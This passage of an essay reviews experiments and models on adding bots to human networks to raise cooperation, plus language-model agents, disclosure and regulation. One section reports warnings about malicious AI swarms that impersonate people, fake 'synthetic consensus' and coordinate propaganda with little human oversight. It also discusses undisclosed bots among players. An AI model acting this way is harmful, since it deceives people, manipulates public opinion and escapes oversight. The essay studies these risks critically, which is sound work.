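The comparison with the other groups at the end of the experiment is more convincing. Cooperation finished 43 points higher in groups where bots aimed their offers at defectors than in groups without bots. Random offers alone account for about 32 of those points, and aiming them at defectors added about 11. Most of the benefit may therefore come from giving people more chances to change their ties.

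Each condition had only eight groups. The rise in cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4% was significant when the researchers treated each group as one observation (p=0.020). They report p<0.001 for the comparisons with each of the other strategies, but the model they used for these let groups differ only in their average cooperation, not in their trend over time, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

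### One bot with a mixed rule

In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis gave each of eight groups a single bot with five ties, about as many as the average person had. It always cooperated, and its rule depended on what people had done in the previous round:

- If a neighbour had defected, the bot dropped that person and formed a tie with a randomly chosen cooperator.
- If a neighbour had cooperated but was tied to a defector, the bot offered the neighbour a chance to break that tie.
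- If a neighbour and all of the neighbour's contacts had cooperated, the bot offered an introduction to another cooperator.

Cooperation was substantially higher than in the groups without bots from the first experiment. Introductions eventually made up more than half of the bot's interventions, although they had failed when used alone. The timing probably explains this, since the bot made introductions only for cooperators who had no defectors around them. But the researchers did not test the parts of the rule separately.

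The researchers did not vary the bot's position either. Over time the bot moved to the edge of the network and the people kept cooperating largely on their own, so a bot did not need to stay at the centre in this game.

The bots need a little more than local knowledge, which is all the paper describes them as using. To find a cooperator among people it has no tie to, a bot needs a record of how those people behaved. A game server has that record, but a bot in an ordinary online community might not.

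### When people know which members are bots

Players in the main experiments did not know that their groups contained bots. This matters for practical use because many organisations would not want to hide bots among their members.

Shirado and Christakis repeated the best condition of the colouring game with 340 more people, this time labelling the bots on screen. Groups took 153.4 seconds with visible bots and 103.1 with hidden ones. The difference was not significant (p=0.435), but with only 20 groups in each condition, the test could easily have missed a real loss of speed. One player left the bots to sort themselves out and worked with the human neighbours, while another kept changing colour to give the bots more flexibility.

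In the public-goods game, the researchers told players which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots. The bots' offers to break ties with defectors still raised cooperation. This result is encouraging, although it again rests on eight groups.

### Creative search and language models

In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024) tested bots on a task with no fixed set of choices. They put 1,875 people in 125 groups of 15 to search for a hidden noun among 20,000. Words closer in meaning to the target scored more points, and players could see their neighbours' latest guesses. Two bots carried guesses between different parts of the network. Depending on the condition, each bot passed on the neighbour's word most like the others, the one least like the others, or a random one.

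None of the bots improved performance overall. Bots that passed on the most typical word helped only in easier versions of the game, which had relatively few or no misleading high-scoring words. Even there, they raised the average quality of guesses but did not significantly improve the best guess. In the colouring game, however, bots were most useful when the puzzle was hard. The two results are compatible, because random moves help a group that is stuck, while repeating a typical idea helps when most people are already getting closer to the answer.

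Ueshima and colleagues write that bots "can afford to be dumb" because the people around them are smart. The experiments partly support this. A few lines of code were enough to change how a group behaved, but equally simple bots often did nothing useful. The designer has to know what is keeping the group from doing better. The single bot in the 2020 study worked only after a first experiment had shown which offers it should make.

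Language models can adapt to a situation without a rule written for it. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) used a similar word game, in which players took turns of ten guesses and passed their best word to the next player. Some groups had only people, some had only agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some had a random mixture of the two. The mixed groups scored 87.8 on average and the AI-only groups 65.3. Human-only groups also scored lower than the mixed groups on average, but caught up by the last two rounds.

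*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) found a similar pattern in creative writing. AI agents started ahead, but their work became less varied. Mixed groups started behind and gradually improved.

In the word game, individual people did not score significantly better in mixed groups than in human-only ones, but the AI agents scored much better when they worked with people. Without people, the agents stayed close to the word they received in 99% of rounds, even when that word was poor. Li and colleagues conclude that people supplied the variety that moved the agents towards better words. Noisy bots had supplied similar variety to people in Christakis's colouring game.

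## How many bots to add, and how the method can do harm

The colouring and public-goods experiments did not vary the number of bots while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how many a designer should add. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) use a mathematical model to study this question in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, and find that cooperation peaks when bots make up an intermediate share of the network.

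### A model of people and bots

In the model, every node has *k* ties, and each simulated person either cooperates or defects with all neighbours. A cooperator loses *c* for each neighbour and gives that neighbour a benefit *b*, while a defector loses and gives nothing. At each step, one randomly chosen person copies a neighbour's behaviour, and is more likely to copy a neighbour who earns more. Bots are placed at random nodes and never change their behaviour. In the basic version, nobody copies them.

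Fu and colleagues compare two kinds of bot. A neutral bot gives and takes nothing, so it is equivalent to an empty place in the network. A tit-for-tat-like bot gives a cooperator *b* − *c*, the same payoff as a tie to another cooperator, and gives a defector nothing.

Suppose that a person who helps loses 2 and the person helped gains 7. When a cooperator is tied to a defector, the cooperator loses 2 and the defector gains 7. If a bot that plays something like tit-for-tat replaces the defector, the cooperator gains a net 5 instead, and if it replaces the cooperator, the defector gains nothing. When there are few bots, most ties still connect people to each other, and defectors keep earning more than the cooperators they exploit.

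Too many bots keep cooperators apart. Cooperators do well near other cooperators, and defectors rarely change unless they have a cooperator to copy. In a network where everyone has four ties, about 6% of people have only bots for neighbours when half the nodes are bots, and 41% do when 80% of the nodes are bots.

### How many bots are enough

Fu and colleagues calculate the share of bots above which people cooperate more than half the time in the long run. Half is the natural dividing line because people in the model would cooperate half the time if earnings had no influence on whom they copied. For tit-for-tat-like bots, the threshold is

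((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1) ÷ (*k* − 1)

and for neutral bots it is

((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1) ÷ ((*c*/*b*)(*k* − 1))

If each player has four ties and *c*/*b* = 2/7, as in the example above, the thresholds are 1/21 (about 5%) for tit-for-tat-like bots and 1/6 (about 17%) for neutral ones. If the cost of helping is half the benefit, they rise to 33% and 67%. When the benefit is more than *k* times the cost, no bots are needed for cooperation.

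It may seem odd that bots that do nothing can help at all. Rearranging the second formula shows why. With a share *p* of neutral bots, people cooperate more than half the time if

*b*/*c* > 1 + (*k* − 1)(1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the average number of human neighbours of someone whom another person might copy. One of their ties leads to the person copying them, and each of the others leads to a person with probability 1 − *p*. Neutral bots therefore help by leaving people with fewer human contacts, which a designer could also achieve without bots. The 2020 experiment offers some support for this, since Shirado and Christakis found that human players with more neighbours were less likely to cooperate.

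Cooperation can remain low even after the threshold is passed. The table shows the long-run cooperation rates from the paper's approximate formula for its main simulations, in which *k* is 4 and *c*/*b* is 2/7.

| Share of bots | Cooperation with neutral bots | Cooperation with tit-for-tat-like bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 15% | 49% | 64% |
| 40% | 55% | 78% |
| 80% | 53% | 61% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula and the simulations diverge once bots outnumber people. In the simulations, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40 to 50% of the network, far more than the 15% (three in 20) that Shirado and Christakis used in the colouring game.

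### How far the model applies to people

No human subjects took part, and the simulated people respond only slightly to what others earn, an assumption called weak selection that makes the mathematics tractable. In the main simulations, a person is about 1% more likely to copy the highest possible earner, a defector surrounded by four cooperators, than someone who earns nothing. Each simulation runs for four billion steps, which gives every person at least five million chances to change, while players in the public-goods experiment had 30 rounds.

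That experiment is still a useful comparison, because its tit-for-tat bots did little to stop cooperation from declining. Helping cost half of what it was worth, and players started with about 5.4 neighbours, one of them a bot. Bots thus made up about 18% of a player's neighbours, below the model's threshold of about 39% for those values. The result is consistent with the model, but it is a weak test because each bot had one tie and players could change their ties, which people in the model cannot do.

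Fu and colleagues mostly leave the choice of strategic positions to future work. Their supplement includes simulations in which agents run by language models occupy either random nodes or hubs, though their neighbours are still simulated. Some agents are slow to punish defection, some punish it more harshly and some always cooperate. There is again a minimum and a best number of agents, and both depend on how strictly the agents police their neighbours.

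This evidence doesn't justify filling half of an online community with bots. Adding bots can make a group worse even when each one is well designed, so a pilot should test several numbers of bots. The 67% threshold is especially uncertain because it lies in the range where the approximation is no longer accurate.

### The claim about free-riding bots

Fu and colleagues do not discuss bots that always defect, but their formula covers them. Whether a bot always defects or always cooperates, cooperating with it costs *c* and does not change what it gives. According to the formula, neither kind can move cooperation from one side of the halfway line to the other, however many there are. If bots that always defect make people selfish, it must be because people copy them or lose faith in the group.

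Christakis has twice written that a few free-riding bots make people selfish. In a 2019 essay for *The Atlantic*, he described a game in which several thousand people could keep their money or donate it to their neighbours. Two-thirds were generous at first. After the researchers added a few selfish bots posing as people, the human players eventually stopped cooperating altogether. He described the same result in *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI*, a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, but gave the sample as 1,024 people in 64 groups.

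Those numbers are from the 2020 public-goods experiment, in which every bot either cooperated or played tit-for-tat. The experiment had eight conditions with eight groups each, which accounts for all 64 groups, and the paper's supplement lists the same conditions as its main text. Shirado (2020), in *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset*, describes the data as covering the same 1,024 people and mentions no free-riding bots. No title on the Human Nature Lab's list of AI papers refers to an experiment with free-riding bots either.

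In the closest published result, cooperation fell when bots offered to introduce people to cooperators. But those bots were cooperators themselves, and almost a third of the players were still cooperating at the end. The 2019 essay may describe a separate, unpublished experiment, since it mentions a larger sample. The two essays are the only sources for the claim, and readers cannot check how many bots there were or how large the effect was.

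*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an independent experiment that found no such collapse. People played a public-goods game in groups with a bot that always contributed, contributed if others did, or free-rode. In all three cases, average contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 over ten rounds. Groups with a free-riding bot tended to give slightly more than groups whose bot contributed conditionally. However, players saw only anonymous, aggregate feedback, so they could not single out the free-rider. In Christakis's games, players see what each neighbour does, so a free-rider might do more damage.

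Christakis described another harm in the 2023 essay, writing that auto-steering and auto-braking eroded the habit of taking turns to give way, and that crashes became more frequent when people later drove without help. This claim does rest on a published experiment, *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023), by Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, in which 150 pairs of people drove robotic vehicles remotely. But its abstract reports that auto-braking made people more willing to give way, so the essay was wrong to blame both systems. Evidently, small differences in what a machine does for people can change whether it helps or harms the way they treat each other.

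### Swarms that imitate public agreement

The harms so far are side effects, but someone could also use bots to damage a group on purpose. Christakis and 21 co-authors warn about this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards shared objectives while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms.

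An operator could have such agents map a social network, find receptive communities and join them. Schroeder and colleagues cite the colouring experiment as evidence that agents acting locally can affect a whole network. They also suggest that swarms might work from the edge of a network, where political mobilisation often begins, so anyone watching only the most popular accounts could miss them.

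Their main concern is what they call "synthetic consensus". People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. If a dozen apparently unrelated accounts in someone's feed agree, that person may treat them as a dozen independent judgements, although one operator controls them all. This is a particular danger with complex contagions, which need reinforcement from several contacts. A swarm can supply those contacts itself, whereas a health programme has to persuade several of a person's real friends first.

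Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms, governments and users respond. An earlier campaign they cite gives some reason for doubt. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human staff limited that campaign's speed and scale, and that it also aimed to sow distrust. The colouring experiment is weak support for their case because its players all wanted the same outcome and the bots did not have to change anyone's beliefs.

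There is already evidence for the technical side of the warning. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports University of Southern California research showing that agents can organise such a campaign without human direction. Whether the campaign would change many people's minds is a separate question.

Schroeder and colleagues point out two obstacles for benevolent swarms: outrage and fear tend to spread better online than careful messages, and ethical operators cannot impersonate people. They would allow defensive agents only with clear labels, independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. They call this perhaps their most perilous proposal, because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent.

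### When the network includes language models

Christakis's bots follow fixed rules, so they mostly influence others without being influenced. Language-model agents respond to what they read and can therefore also pass on influence that started elsewhere. Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes a study of this by Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues, published in *npj Complexity* on 6 November 2026.

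Feng and colleagues gave five language models the same choices that people had faced in two earlier experiments after learning what others did. In one experiment, 277 people judged energy policies, and in the other, 284 people decided whether to switch to a messaging app. The models generally had lower adoption thresholds than the people.

The researchers then simulated how a behaviour would spread through 18 real friendship networks of American adolescents if artificial agents replaced some of the members. Across 155,520 simulations, adoption rose with the share of agents, and even a fairly small share increased it.

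For example, suppose everyone has five contacts, and people adopt after two of their contacts have, but agents adopt after only one has. A single adopter can then persuade an agent but not a person. Once the agent adopts, anyone tied to both the agent and the first adopter has two contacts who have adopted, and so adopts too.

This could help a vaccination campaign as easily as a false rumour. It could also mislead an organiser, because early adoption by agents may look like popularity among people. But the models answered structured questions, and the spread was only simulated. The study does not show whether people would give an agent's choice as much weight as a friend's.

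### Consent and disclosure

All players in the 2020 experiment consented to take part, and a Yale ethics committee approved it. Only those in the visible-bot condition knew that some of their neighbours were bots. Christakis writes that the researchers added bots to the colouring game "surreptitiously". Hiding bots is easier to defend in a short game with volunteers than on a social platform, whose users have not signed up for an experiment.

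Network interventions also make consent harder to obtain, because they are meant to affect people the organiser never contacts. Asking a bot's neighbours for permission would leave out everyone affected through them. Some of those people may lose out. Shirado and Christakis call cutting ties to defectors "decentralized ostracism", and a person cut off this way may never learn that a bot suggested it. They also warn that bots could encourage groupthink by bringing people into tight clusters.

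Disclosure would solve part of the problem, but it can weaken the intervention. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines, reports that people cooperate less when they know a partner is a bot. In one experiment it cites, groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people alone. In another, players knew that bots were present but not which members were bots, and cooperation rose only slightly among the bots' direct neighbours.

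Christakis's visible bots did better, although the colouring groups may have been slower with them. This may be because a bot that sets an example relies on people treating it as one of themselves, which a label undermines, while an offer to drop a defector is just as useful from a machine. If this explanation is right, designers who want to be open about their bots should prefer ones that give people options over ones that set an example.

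Schroeder and colleagues think personal AI could play a benign role in civic life when people use it "with clear disclosure and without impersonation". Most of Christakis's experiments would not meet that standard if someone repeated them on a public platform.

### Who chooses the goal

Few real communities agree on a goal as completely as the players in the colouring game did. Where members disagree, whoever programs the bots decides what counts as success. Fu and colleagues write of "steering" populations and list crowd management among the possible uses. In their model, "prosocial" means only that bots reward cooperators more than defectors. A saboteur could reverse the rewards and use the same equations to calculate how many bots it would take to break up a union or a protest movement.

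More cooperation within a group can harm outsiders. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing algorithms made human sellers more likely to collude. Sellers benefit from this cooperation, but customers pay higher prices. An organiser who measures only how well the group's members do would count it as a success.

### Testing and regulating social spillovers

Christakis calls the effects of AI on how people treat one another "social spillovers". In 2019 he compared them to water pollution and second-hand smoke, which society regulates because they harm people who did not choose them. He also cited brake lights, which the law requires mainly to benefit the drivers behind. He called for systematic research into these effects and discussion of how to regulate them, and suggested that people may need a new social contract with machines. In 2023 he asked governments to require more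 safety testing and to check whether AI systems are "aligned with human social interests".

The comparison with pollution is a good one, because a product can please its users and still harm the people around them. A company that tests its assistant only on satisfied customers will not notice that harm. But Christakis does not say what a regulator should measure, or how much harm is too much. A regulator could start with a design like that of his experiments, assigning some groups to use a system and others not to, then comparing how people in each group treat one another, including people who never used the system themselves. The driving study is a reason to test again after the system is switched off. The trials would need to be large, because with eight groups per condition, as in the public-goods experiment, a regulator could easily miss a moderate harm.

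Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run continuous, audited detection of coordinated accounts, and to let users label or hide posts that probably come from swarms. They also propose an international "AI Influence Observatory" to collect evidence of campaigns. Fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that platforms sell to advertisers, so Schroeder and colleagues would enforce the rules financially, for example by removing noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores.

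Each measure can go wrong. A sudden wave of genuine protest can resemble a swarm, and a requirement to prove one's identity would exclude people without documents and endanger dissidents. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting verified users post anonymously. Their proposals mainly target operators who hide from the platform, and offer less protection when the platform itself places the bots and chooses what to steer its users towards.
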